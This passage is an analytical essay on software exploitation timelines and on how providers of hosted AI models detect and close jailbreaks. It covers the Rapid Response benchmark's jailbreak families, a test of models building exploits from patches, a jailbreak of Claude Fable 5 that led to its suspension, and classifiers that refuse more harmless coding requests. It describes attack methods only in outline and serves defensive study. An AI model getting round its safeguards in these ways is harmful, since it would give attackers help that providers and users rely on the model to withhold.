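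Exploits often arrived before the patch in 2018 as well. Mandiant found that most exploitation of flaws in 2018 and 2019 began before the patch or within a few days of it, so a minority of flaws first exploited much later must have produced the 63-day average for those years. According to CPO Magazine, at least a quarter of exploited flaws in earlier years were not attacked until more than six months after disclosure, whereas in 2023 only two n-days took that long. If a quarter of n-days are first exploited after at least 180 days, they alone add at least 45 days to the n-day average. The time to exploit a typical flaw may therefore have changed much less than the averages suggest.

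Part of the drop may also disappear as later exploits are counted. Mandiant's analysis of flaws disclosed in 2023 came out in October 2024, so it could not include any that attackers first used after that month. The recent medians from Feutrill and colleagues had the same problem.

A rise in the number of zero-days cannot explain the fall in average time-to-exploit since 2023. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), who track zero-days for Google, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Either attackers used zero-days for longer before the patch, or they exploited n-days sooner, or n-days made up less of the sample. We can't tell which from the average alone.

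A flaw with a negative time to exploit can still do much of its damage after the patch. In 2025, the three flaws Mandiant's investigators saw most often were all zero-days in internet-facing business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least two groups exploited the Microsoft flaw, in its SharePoint document server, before a patch existed, and three more began after the patches came out in late July.

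### What a negative average means

Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws. They start on seven of them 20 days before the patch, and on the other three 10, 20 and 40 days after it. The average time from patch to exploitation is (−140 + 70)/10, or −7 days. No flaw is close to −7, and owners had between 10 and 40 days to install three of the ten patches before attacks began.

Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 analysis were zero-days and 41 were n-days, close to a seven-to-three split. It suggests that better detection may partly explain the high share of zero-days.

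The average can also move when attackers have not become any faster:

- If investigators discover that one of the seven early attacks began 80 days before the patch instead of 20, the average falls from −7 to −13.
- If software makers take ten days longer to patch the seven zero-days, it falls to −14.
- If attackers exploit ten more flaws, each one day after its patch, it rises to −3, although attackers are now using twice as many flaws.

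The last case matters because exploits that are easy to develop would probably lead to many more attacks soon after patches. These attacks would increase harm while bringing the average closer to zero, which a team watching only the average could mistake for an improvement.

### Counting from disclosure instead

Suppose the public learns of a flaw on day 0, attackers use it on day 3 and the maker releases a patch on day 10. The time to exploit is 3 days if counted from disclosure and −7 days if counted from the patch. The patch-based figure better describes what the owner of an affected system could do, because no patch existed when attackers used the flaw.

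Some datasets also record every attack before disclosure as day zero. If each of the ten flaws above became public on the day of its patch, their average in such a dataset would be +7 days instead of −7, and their median would be zero.

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a critique of European product security law, cites a series built from 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits. In 2018 the median flaw had an exploit 771 days after its disclosure. By 2021 the median delay was 68 days, two years later it was 5.3 days, and for 2025 it was zero. Over the same years, the share of flaws with an exploit on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%. A curve fitted to the series projects a median of one day in 2028, which is odd because the median had already reached zero in 2025. The steep early fall may also be partly because recent flaws have had less time for late exploits to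 appear.

The security company Rapid7 instead measures the time from a flaw's publication to its entry in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) reports that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. The median is unlikely to fall below zero, because CISA seldom lists a flaw before it is published.

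Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, found a far longer interval. Exploitation followed disclosure for 2,389 of the flaws they studied, by a median of 298 days. It preceded disclosure for only 69, by a median of 4.3 days.

### When the date comes from a catalogue

The CIRCL figures seem to contradict those from Google's Mandiant. In Mandiant's 2023 analysis, 70% of the flaws were zero-days. Among the 366 CIRCL flaws whose patch and exploitation dates could be put in order, only 16% were exploited before the patch. The other 84% were patched first, by a median of 188 days.

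Most of the gap probably comes from the catalogue listings that supply 2,401 of CIRCL's 3,756 exploitation dates. Only 875 come from first-hand detections, nearly all by decoy machines set up to attract attacks. CISA listed 287 flaws on November 3, 2021, the day its catalogue opened, including some that attackers had used for years. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded 135 pairs of dates that fell on days when many flaws were listed at once. But listings added one at a time can also be months late, and those cases remain in the results.

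Late patch dates cause the opposite error, making an n-day look like a zero-day. Only 590 of the 3,758 exploited flaws had a dated patch, and 532 of those dates came from Microsoft or from Red Hat, which distributes a version of Linux. When the flaw is in an open-source component, Red Hat's package may appear months after the component's developers publish the fix. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy conclude that the net direction of the two kinds of error is unknown, so their intervals are neither upper nor lower limits on the real ones.

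In one catalogue, 375 listing dates were also copied from the flaws' publication times. Treating these as real listing dates raised the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 69 to 157, most of which appeared to have been exploited only a fraction of a second before disclosure.

These results mean that outsiders cannot check the estimate of −7 days against public records. They do not refute it, because it rests on different evidence. Mandiant's own analysts call their 2023 figures conservative because the first day of exploitation is rarely published, or is given only to the month or quarter. An uncertainty of a month or a quarter is much larger than the six-day difference between the 2024 and 2025 averages.

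### The flaws that nobody saw exploited

All of these averages exclude flaws without known exploitation. CIRCL's copy of the main public catalogue contains 418,263 flaws, and only 3,690 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, have evidence of exploitation. If attackers exploit ten of 1,000 new flaws, on average a week before the patch, that average applies only to those ten and not to the other 990. However, owners cannot tell in advance which ten attackers will exploit.

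Which cases are known also depends on who is looking. Mandiant gets much of its information from the organisations that hire it. CISA's catalogue serves the needs of US federal agencies. Decoy machines record only attacks on themselves. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a notice on Google's security forum, explains that Mandiant also leaves out products whose makers have ended support. This excludes many of the "forever day" flaws that CERT/CC describes.

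The statistics probably under-represent careful attackers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program placed on network equipment that ordinary security software cannot monitor. The intruders stayed for an average of 393 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so investigators often cannot find out how such an intruder got in. A zero-day used this way may be missing from the statistics or recorded with a start date that is much too late, and either error would make the average less negative than it should be.

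### Exploits built from published patches

AI does not seem to have caused the fall up to 2025. Kutscher writes that Google does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures. But AI could shorten the time attackers need after a patch, which is L in the exposure formula. Brumley and co-authors showed in 2008 that a computer can derive exploits from patches, and language models have made the method far more widely applicable.

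An early sign was how much published information helped models exploit flaws. Mayoral-Vilches cites an April 2024 test in which an AI agent built on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had their public descriptions, but only one (7%) without them.

In June 2026, Anthropic published a larger test, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which gave its models the patches themselves. It used 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Firefox's source code is public, but for Windows the models had only compiled programs and Microsoft's short public notices. All 21 Windows flaws allow someone with a limited account on a machine to take full control of it.

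The researchers first checked whether a model could trigger the flaw and crash the unpatched program without crashing the patched one. They then asked for a working exploit, which had to run the attacker's own code in the Firefox test or gain full control in the Windows test. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a limited group of organisations, got the best results.

| | Firefox | Windows |
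|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws triggered by Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by the next best model | 2 | 0 |

The 31 minutes often quoted from this test is therefore the time to the first crash, not to control of a Windows machine. All 18 Windows crashes took less than six hours and cost about $2,200 in model use. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. In the Firefox test, the first working exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours.

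The reported times favour the model because each is the fastest of three attempts at a flaw, and the Windows figures leave out about two hours of automated preparation. The model's success also varied. In a separate run of 50 attempts per Firefox flaw, it triggered only seven of the 18 flaws on every attempt.

The test also covered only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the browser's code engine alone, and a real attack would also have to get past the browser's other defences. An attacker targeting Windows would first need access to the machine. Xiao and colleagues say that attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Models to which Anthropic normally applies safeguards ran without them, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get from those models.

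Within those limits, the results leave owners with much less warning. Xiao and colleagues compare them with the WannaCry attacks of 2017, which began 59 days after the patch, and with a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 n-days took at least a month to exploit. They also report that Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated unlikely. Owners who delay patches because of low ratings are relying on predictions about human attackers.

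### How much a head start was worth

Even automatic updates are slower than this. Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's Windows Autopatch as an example of fast patching. It typically offers an update to 90% of a company's devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. They write that all eight exploits would have been ready before any device received the update. The schedule doesn't support a claim that strong, because a service that reaches 90% of devices by day 7 must reach some of them earlier.

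The table below compares a 30-day head start with none for 1,000 systems. It uses the system-days formula for the two slower groups. For automatic updates, it assumes that every system waits for the forced restart, which is the worst case.

| How owners patch | Exposure if exploitation starts 30 days after the patch | Exposure if it starts on patch day |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically, finished by day 11 | 0 | 11,000 |
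| Average delay of 65 days | 40,900 | 64,900 |
| Average delay of 144 days | 116,900 | 144,000 |

Instant exploits add about 27,000 system-days of exposure for slow owners and 11,000 for fast ones. Fast owners, unlike slow ones, used to finish patching before attacks began, and they lose that protection. Even so, automatic updates leave less than a tenth of the exposure that an average patching delay of 144 days does.

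Firefox users face an extra delay that they cannot shorten. Mozilla usually adds a fix to Firefox's public source code before it ships the new version. For the patches in the test, the median gap was 19 days, during which an attacker could read the fix but ordinary users had nothing to install. If an exploit takes an hour to write, 1,000 users would accumulate about 19,000 system-days of exposure before they could update. Mozilla has since started shipping its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

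### Owners are fixing a smaller share

Meanwhile, the organisations that run vulnerable software are falling behind on flaws that attackers are known to use. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, cites the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which draws on more than a billion records of detected flaws. These are its figures for flaws in CISA's catalogue:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
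|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Left entirely untouched | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |

According to Qualys, a security company that contributed data to the report, the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days, counting only closed cases. Detections rose 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Security teams closed a smaller share of them, but about as quickly as before.

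If Verizon's percentages applied to the Qualys detections, teams would have closed about 112 million in 2024 and 137 million in 2025, an increase of 22%. The number left open would still have more than doubled, from 183 million to 390 million. The calculation is rough because Verizon counts a flaw as fully fixed only when an organisation has dealt with every copy.

The drop in the share of systems patched adds much more exposure than the longer median delay. In an example with 1,000 systems over one year, exploitation starts on patch day. If 38% of the systems are patched with a median delay of 32 days and the rest never are, total exposure is about 244,000 system-days. If 26% are patched with a median delay of 43 days, it is about 286,000, or 17% more. With 26% patched and the median still at 32 days, exposure would be 282,000, so the smaller share accounts for about nine tenths of the increase.

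The calculation exaggerates the totals because it counts partly fixed flaws as entirely unfixed, and these made up 58% of the total in 2025. But it still shows why a faster median would help little if the same teams only reached their usual cases sooner. Sistany adds that 60–70% of the catalogued flaws were still open after seven days, however mature an organisation's security programme was.

### Shorter deadlines and fewer of them

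CISA's response was to stop treating all known exploited flaws alike. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on June 10, 2026, applies to civilian agencies of the US federal government and replaces two earlier directives with fixed deadlines. Agencies now sort flaws by four criteria:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the internet
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws
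- whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack
- how much control a successful attack would give

A flaw that meets all four must be fixed within three days. Lower-priority flaws get more time, and those in the lowest group can wait until the system's next major upgrade or rebuild, with no fixed date. A flaw's priority falls if the affected system is taken off the internet and rises if the flaw is added to the catalogue.

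The three days begin when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on one of its own systems, whichever comes first. Rapid7 found a median of five days between publication and listing, so an agency that waited for the listing would typically have until about eight days after the flaw became public, while the exploits in Anthropic's test took hours. Counting from the agency's own discovery removes much of the wait for listing if the agency scans its systems often.

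A short deadline also makes the time before the patch a larger share of total exposure. Suppose attackers exploit a flaw for a week before its patch is released. If 1,000 systems all install the patch three days after its release, exposure is 10,000 system-days, 70% of it before the patch. With an average delay of 144 days, the same week made up less than 5%. Agencies that meet the deadline can therefore reduce the remaining harm mostly by acting before a patch exists.

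They can do that with temporary mitigations, such as switching off the affected feature or disconnecting the system. Mandiant advises organisations to isolate web-facing servers strictly, because attackers often target them through both zero-days and n-days. In the example above, if half the owners disconnected their systems two days after the attacks began, exposure would fall from 10,000 to 6,000 system-days. That would require someone to notice and announce the attack within those two days, and owners to respond. In 2002, very few owners of vulnerable OpenSSL servers changed the one setting that would have protected them.

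### What regulators can see

Sistany argues that CISA could tie a deadline to an agency's own discovery of a flaw only because it can see what agencies find. An earlier directive required them to report their flaws automatically to a shared dashboard, so an agency that stopped looking would be easy to spot. No authority can see a software maker's internal list of flaws in this way.

Rules for makers therefore tend to depend on events that outsiders can observe. Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report a flaw within 24 hours and give more detail within 72 hours, but only once someone is actively exploiting it. The act's duties to handle and repair flaws apply from December 11, 2027. Until then, a maker that finds a flaw itself, rates it as serious and postpones the repair has no duty under the act to report or fix it.

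A compliance specialist told Sistany that makers would rather repair such flaws early than risk the 24-hour report. Sistany accepts that they have this incentive but thinks it mainly affects which flaws they repair first. It does not give them more engineers, and it leads them to prioritise flaws that outsiders are likely to find soon over those that would do the most damage. If makers had to repair every flaw they knew about, the cheapest way to comply would be to look for fewer flaws, an objection Sistany traces to Rescorla.

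Mayoral-Vilches is more pessimistic. He argues that a product can meet every requirement on the day of its assessment and become easy to attack a week later, when an AI agent finds an existing flaw. He proposes continuous testing by AI agents instead, a change that would benefit his employer, Alias Robotics, which develops such agents. The results he cites for older models are also modest, with the best systems solving about 13% of the tasks in one realistic benchmark and about 20% in another.

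### Known but unfixed flaws

Sistany's main claim is that cheap discovery has moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to fixing them. He measures this with remediation coverage, the share of identified flaws that the maker has fixed, and he wants makers to calculate it every time they release a product:

coverage = flaws fixed / flaws identified

He calls the remainder the residue, meaning the flaws that a maker knows about and decides to ship. A flaw counts as identified once someone has confirmed it and removed duplicate reports. A temporary mitigation does not count as a fix, because the flaw is still in the product.

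He gives three reasons why the unfixed flaws are worse than their number alone would suggest. Teams tend to make the easiest repairs first, which leaves flaws in a product's basic design, and these are often the most useful to attackers. He concedes exceptions, such as a memory error in code that reads files from strangers, which is easy to fix and useful to attackers. The list of unfixed flaws also becomes a target, since a thief would get confirmed and ranked weaknesses without having to search for them. Finally, the list shows that the maker knew about each flaw, which can count against the maker in court, while buyers never learn of the flaws they take on.

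Automated repair could undermine the argument, and Sistany cites research systems that produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some benchmarks. He replies that those benchmarks contain flaws that someone has already located and can reproduce, which are the easiest to repair. Testing a patch, adapting it to older versions and persuading customers to upgrade may cost more than writing it, though he acknowledges that no published breakdown of costs confirms this. Nobody publishes makers' coverage either, so his evidence comes from Verizon's figures on how organisations install patches.

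Sistany goes too far in saying that coverage determines exposure. Attackers can exploit a flaw whether or not the product's maker knows about it, and he says that the technical exposure is the same either way. Suppose a product contains 1,000 flaws. Its maker finds 100 and fixes 60, so coverage is 60% and 940 flaws remain. With AI tools, the maker finds 500 and fixes 120. Coverage falls to 24%, but only 880 flaws remain, so the product has improved.

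Coverage is a good measure of danger when attackers find the same flaws as the maker. If they had found the same 100, they could have used the 40 that the maker left unfixed. If similar AI tools lead them to the same 500, they can use 380, which is 9.5 times as many. The open-source flaws that Anthropic reported are a plausible example, because anyone can scan the same public code. Aspen Digital's figures imply that coverage of those flaws was 14% by May 2026.

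## 2023–2026: how a company that hosts its model closes a jailbreak

When a company runs an AI model on its own servers, a change to a safeguard applies to every user's next request. In conventional software, most of the exposure comes from machines whose owners haven't installed the patch. A hosted model has no such machines, so the length of the window depends on how quickly the company notices a jailbreak and fixes it.

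### From software flaws to jailbreaks

Each event in the life of a software flaw has a counterpart for a jailbreak.

| Event | Software flaw | Jailbreak of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The maker ships code with a mistake in it | The provider releases a model whose safeguards miss some wordings |
| Discovery | Someone finds the mistake | Someone finds a wording that gets through |
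| Exploit | Someone writes a working attack, sometimes weeks later | The wording already works |
| Disclosure | The public learns of the flaw | The finder posts the wording, or a journalist describes it |
| Patch release | The maker publishes a fix | The provider finishes a new safeguard |
| Patch deployment | Each owner installs the fix | The provider switches the safeguard on for everyone |

For a hosted model, the last two events are practically the same, so the average deployment delay, 1/β, falls to nearly zero. The exposure formula N·(d + 1/β) then reduces to N·d, where d is the detection lag plus the time the provider needs for a fix. With instant deployment, the 151,000 system-days calculated earlier for a week-long zero-day on 1,000 slowly patched machines would fall to 7,000.

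Some delay remains because providers also sell their models through other companies' clouds. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reported that the model returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, while access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft was still being restored. But a lag of days on a few platforms is short compared with the months that software owners take to patch.

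Instant deployment changes which improvements are worth making. In Lohn and Jackson's model, writing patches faster helped little because installing them took so long. For a hosted model, only detection and repair take time. If a provider needs five days to notice a jailbreak and two to fix it, halving the repair time shortens the window by 14%, and halving the detection time shortens it by 36%.

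Attackers also cannot study the fix as they could a software patch. The old and new versions of a classifier both stay on the provider's servers, so attackers cannot compare them. They can only send requests and see which ones fail.

Because there is only one service to attack, N in the formula is better defined as the number of people using the jailbreak, which also brings the formula closer to Schneier's curve of danger. If one person keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it every day, closing it after three days instead of seven cuts its use by 57%. If someone posts it and the number of users doubles daily from one, the same speed-up cuts total use by 94%, from 127 user-days to 7. Fast repair therefore helps most against jailbreaks that spread, which are also the easiest to notice.

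### What the provider can do

A provider can respond to a jailbreak in four main ways: monitoring use, updating classifiers, banning accounts and withdrawing the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights can do none of these for the copies that people have downloaded.

Monitoring shortens the detection lag. A new jailbreak works only if the live safeguards miss it, so detecting it requires slower or broader checks. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a family of OpenAI models, describes both live safeguards and broader checks. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes an answer, and other systems scan certain conversations and block unsafe outputs in real time. Separate automated systems look for patterns across conversations that would not be visible in any single exchange.

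Providers usually close a jailbreak by updating a classifier. They can retrain it or move the line between what it allows and what it blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the second adjustment a "safety margin", in which the classifier deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the line still reaches nothing dangerous. A provider could widen the margin within hours of a report and narrow it again after retraining, but ordinary users would have more requests refused in the meantime. OpenAI writes that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's most capable model, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. To reduce the disruption to harmless users, it lets them retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

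Bans reduce the number of attackers and the number of tries each one gets. Suppose a classifier lets through 1% of attempts at random. An attacker with 100 tries has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the provider closes an account after ten blocked requests, the chance per account falls to just under 10%, so the attacker would need ten or eleven accounts on average to succeed once. Real attempts aren't independent, and people can open new accounts, but bans can still make an imperfect classifier a serious obstacle.

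Tests of OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 offer some evidence of this. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, looked for universal jailbreaks that would allow biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, by the end, developing such an attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing, but OpenAI had switched bans off for the testers. A person who buys a finished jailbreak sets off far fewer flags, though, so bans work better against the people who develop jailbreaks than against their customers.

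Withdrawing the model closes the window immediately, even if nobody yet understands the jailbreak, but it also cuts off every legitimate user. Software makers can rarely withdraw a product this way, because their programs run on other people's machines.

### Rapid Response, the first test

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of answering jailbreaks quickly instead of trying to prevent them all. Fixed defences had a poor record, and attackers had publicly broken some within hours of release, so they tested how well a provider could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

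Their benchmark has six families of attack. They include an automated attacker that keeps rewording a request until it works, a conversation that drifts towards a forbidden subject, a long series of invented examples in which a model complies, and requests written in a cipher. For each family, the researchers produced three sets of attacks: one for the defence to learn from, one of the same kind to test it on, and one of an altered kind. For example, a defence that had seen one simple cipher was then tested on Morse code. The altered set represents attackers who adapt after the provider responds.

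They defended three models, GPT-4o and two smaller ones, each with a classifier that read the user's input first. In every case, another language model first wrote up to 1,000 imitations of the observed jailbreaks, a step the researchers call proliferation. Five methods then used the imitations:

- Guard fine-tuning: retrain the input classifier on the jailbreaks, the imitations and some harmless requests.
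- Regex: have a language model write text patterns that match the attacks, and block anything that fits them.
- Embedding: turn each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a simple statistical classifier on those numbers.
- Guard few-shot: show the input classifier the five known attacks most similar to the new request.
- Defence prompt: add a passage to each user's request that neutralises the attack.

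Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example from each family, it reduced the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of altered ones by 93.6%, on average across the three models. The text patterns reduced the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but lost much more of their effect on altered ones than the classifier did.

The average success rate over both test sets was 12% when the classifier was retrained without imitations, and about 1.3% with 1,000 imitations per family. Using the strongest language model instead of the weakest to write the imitations lowered the success rate by about 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily as the models got stronger. A provider can therefore get much of the improvement by using more computing time, which it can do within hours of a report.

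A large percentage reduction can still leave an attacker with a good chance of success. If altered attacks had succeeded half the time before the update, a 93.6% cut would lower their success rate to about 3%, and ten independent attempts would have a 28% chance of at least one success. For familiar attacks, the same calculation gives a 2% chance.

The benchmark also leaves out the time it takes to notice a jailbreak. It counts only how many examples a defence needs once someone has noticed them. Peng and colleagues assume that a provider can recognise harmful answers only after sending them, because a careful review is too expensive or too slow to run live. The experiment does not measure how long that review would take in practice or how many jailbreaks it would miss. It also does not test an attacker who studies the updated classifier for weaknesses, a possibility the researchers mention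 and leave to later work.

All five methods somewhat raised the refusal rate for harmless users. Retraining raised it least, but the researchers had set the retrained classifier's threshold to match the old refusal rate, and had trained it on harmless requests from the same collection of conversations they used to measure refusals. They acknowledge that part of the good result may come from the classifier fitting that collection. A classifier that has never seen a company's real traffic could do worse.

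Providers have since made this cycle routine. From May to August 2025, OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week, and the institute tested each new version of the safeguards. It sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to engineering repairs, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and extra training for classifiers. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) described an automated attacker that searches for ways to hijack the company's web-browsing agent, so that OpenAI can patch them before criminals use them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor to search for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 such processors running for a year. It continues the search while the model is in use.

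Classifiers also take less compute to run than they used to. Anthropic now screens all conversations with a lightweight classifier and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger system. Because the first stage no longer decides alone, the system refuses fewer harmless requests. Results still differ widely between developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed set of mostly public techniques and found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

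### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a government forced Anthropic to use the least targeted measure available to it. The company had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
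| June 9 | Anthropic releases both versions |
| June 12 | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both for all users |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated an attack. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but they took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone.

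Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the reported technique and left the model itself unchanged. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that in the rest, the model may give information too general to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic does not say how much more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about the model's restrictions when it was first released.

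The 18 days between the order and its end included a joint review of Amazon's evidence, tests on other companies' models, the government's examination of the new safeguards, and its decision, so they don't measure how long the fix took. Anthropic has not published the date the classifier was ready. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned to some organisations four days before the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, which suggests that official approval set at least part of the timetable.

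People could have used the jailbreak on the public model for a little over three days at most, from the release on June 9 to the suspension. The suspension cut off legitimate users for almost 19 days. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, and the company and the government disagreed about that.

### How dangerous was it?

On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the technique had uncovered a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic later reported that three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5,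 could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

If this is right, the suspension barely reduced anyone's exposure, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere on June 13. A window model applied to one provider at a time leaves this out. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the conclusion, and the evidence comes from its own tests. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that examines AI models, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were very strong. That judgement covers the safeguards as a whole, so it does not settle how serious this particular gap was.

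The company's wider objection was that no advanced model resists every carefully designed prompt, so withdrawing a model for each isolated jailbreak would make releases nearly impossible. This seems correct, but it leaves open which jailbreaks should lead to withdrawal, and there was no agreed way to decide. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers another dispute about the model, in which a hacker claimed a jailbreak soon after the launch and Anthropic said it was not a real one.

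Anthropic has since published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores add up to the level:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. If the answer is not at all, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.
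- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Assessors may raise the level afterwards but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the provider has no quick fix, so the scale partly accounts for how long the window will be.

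Anthropic illustrates the first score with the Log4Shell flaw. It rates a jailbroken model finding the flaw in December 2021 as severe, assuming no other tool could have found it then. The same behaviour today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Applied to the Fable 5 report, this reasoning favours Anthropic's side of the dispute, so the choice of comparison tools matters a great deal.

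The last score, discoverability, is zero for a jailbreak that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. But somebody else may have found the same technique even if the reporter keeps it secret. A provider that gives a low score for secrecy is assuming that rediscovery is rare, and Rescorla's case against disclosure depended on the same assumption. Unlike a software maker, the provider could partly check this by searching its stored conversations for earlier uses of the technique.

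Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard severity score for software flaws, and sees it as a sign that AI companies have reached a conclusion security teams reached years ago. CISA's directive for US agencies goes further than either scale by setting a three-day deadline for the most urgent category. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary mitigations "immediately" for the most severe jailbreaks once it has confirmed their severity, but it sets no time limit for that confirmation.

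### How fast providers respond

Providers publish very few response times. The shortest is for two vulnerabilities that CAISI found in July 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. CAISI had combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems available in a user's session and impersonate the user on other websites.

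A month later, Aurascape (2025), a security company, reported another weakness in ChatGPT's agent mode. OpenAI confirmed it the same day, August 4, and patched it within two weeks. Both cases involved the software around the model at least as much as the model's own refusals, so they may be weak evidence of how long it takes to block a new way of wording harmful requests. Companies and their partners are also more likely to publicise quick fixes than slow ones.

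The Fable 5 classifier took at most 18 days, but outsiders don't know exactly how long. For GPT-5.5, it is unclear whether the fix worked. According to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and a configuration problem then prevented them from checking OpenAI's repair. The date of a fix can't be treated as the end of the window of exposure until the fix is shown to work.

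At the other extreme, Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, the maker of Grok, in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The paper also found that Google takes such reports through buttons inside its products, with no acknowledgement and no way to describe the method. Google says this is because fixing jailbreaks needs "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng's results support them for the six families in the benchmark, but don't show that this works for every jailbreak.

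According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic give outsiders a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies' programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements that bar them from publishing findings without permission, even after the jailbreak is fixed. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a cyber programme that requires no such agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies. It also set up a team to watch key reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the open programme to government pressure, because the rules for chemical and biological weapons have not changed even though the stakes there are at least as high.

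All the published times start with a report, so none of them includes the detection lag, which may be the longer part of the window if an attacker found the jailbreak first and kept it private. Providers can measure that lag much more easily than software makers can, because requests pass through the providers' servers. A provider could run its new classifier over stored conversations, find the first use and publish the interval without giving details of the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would publish the time to fix for each model, and the same record could include the first use. They also say companies have a reason to resist, because a written record of known risks could help people sue them.

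### Where a jailbreak differs from a flaw

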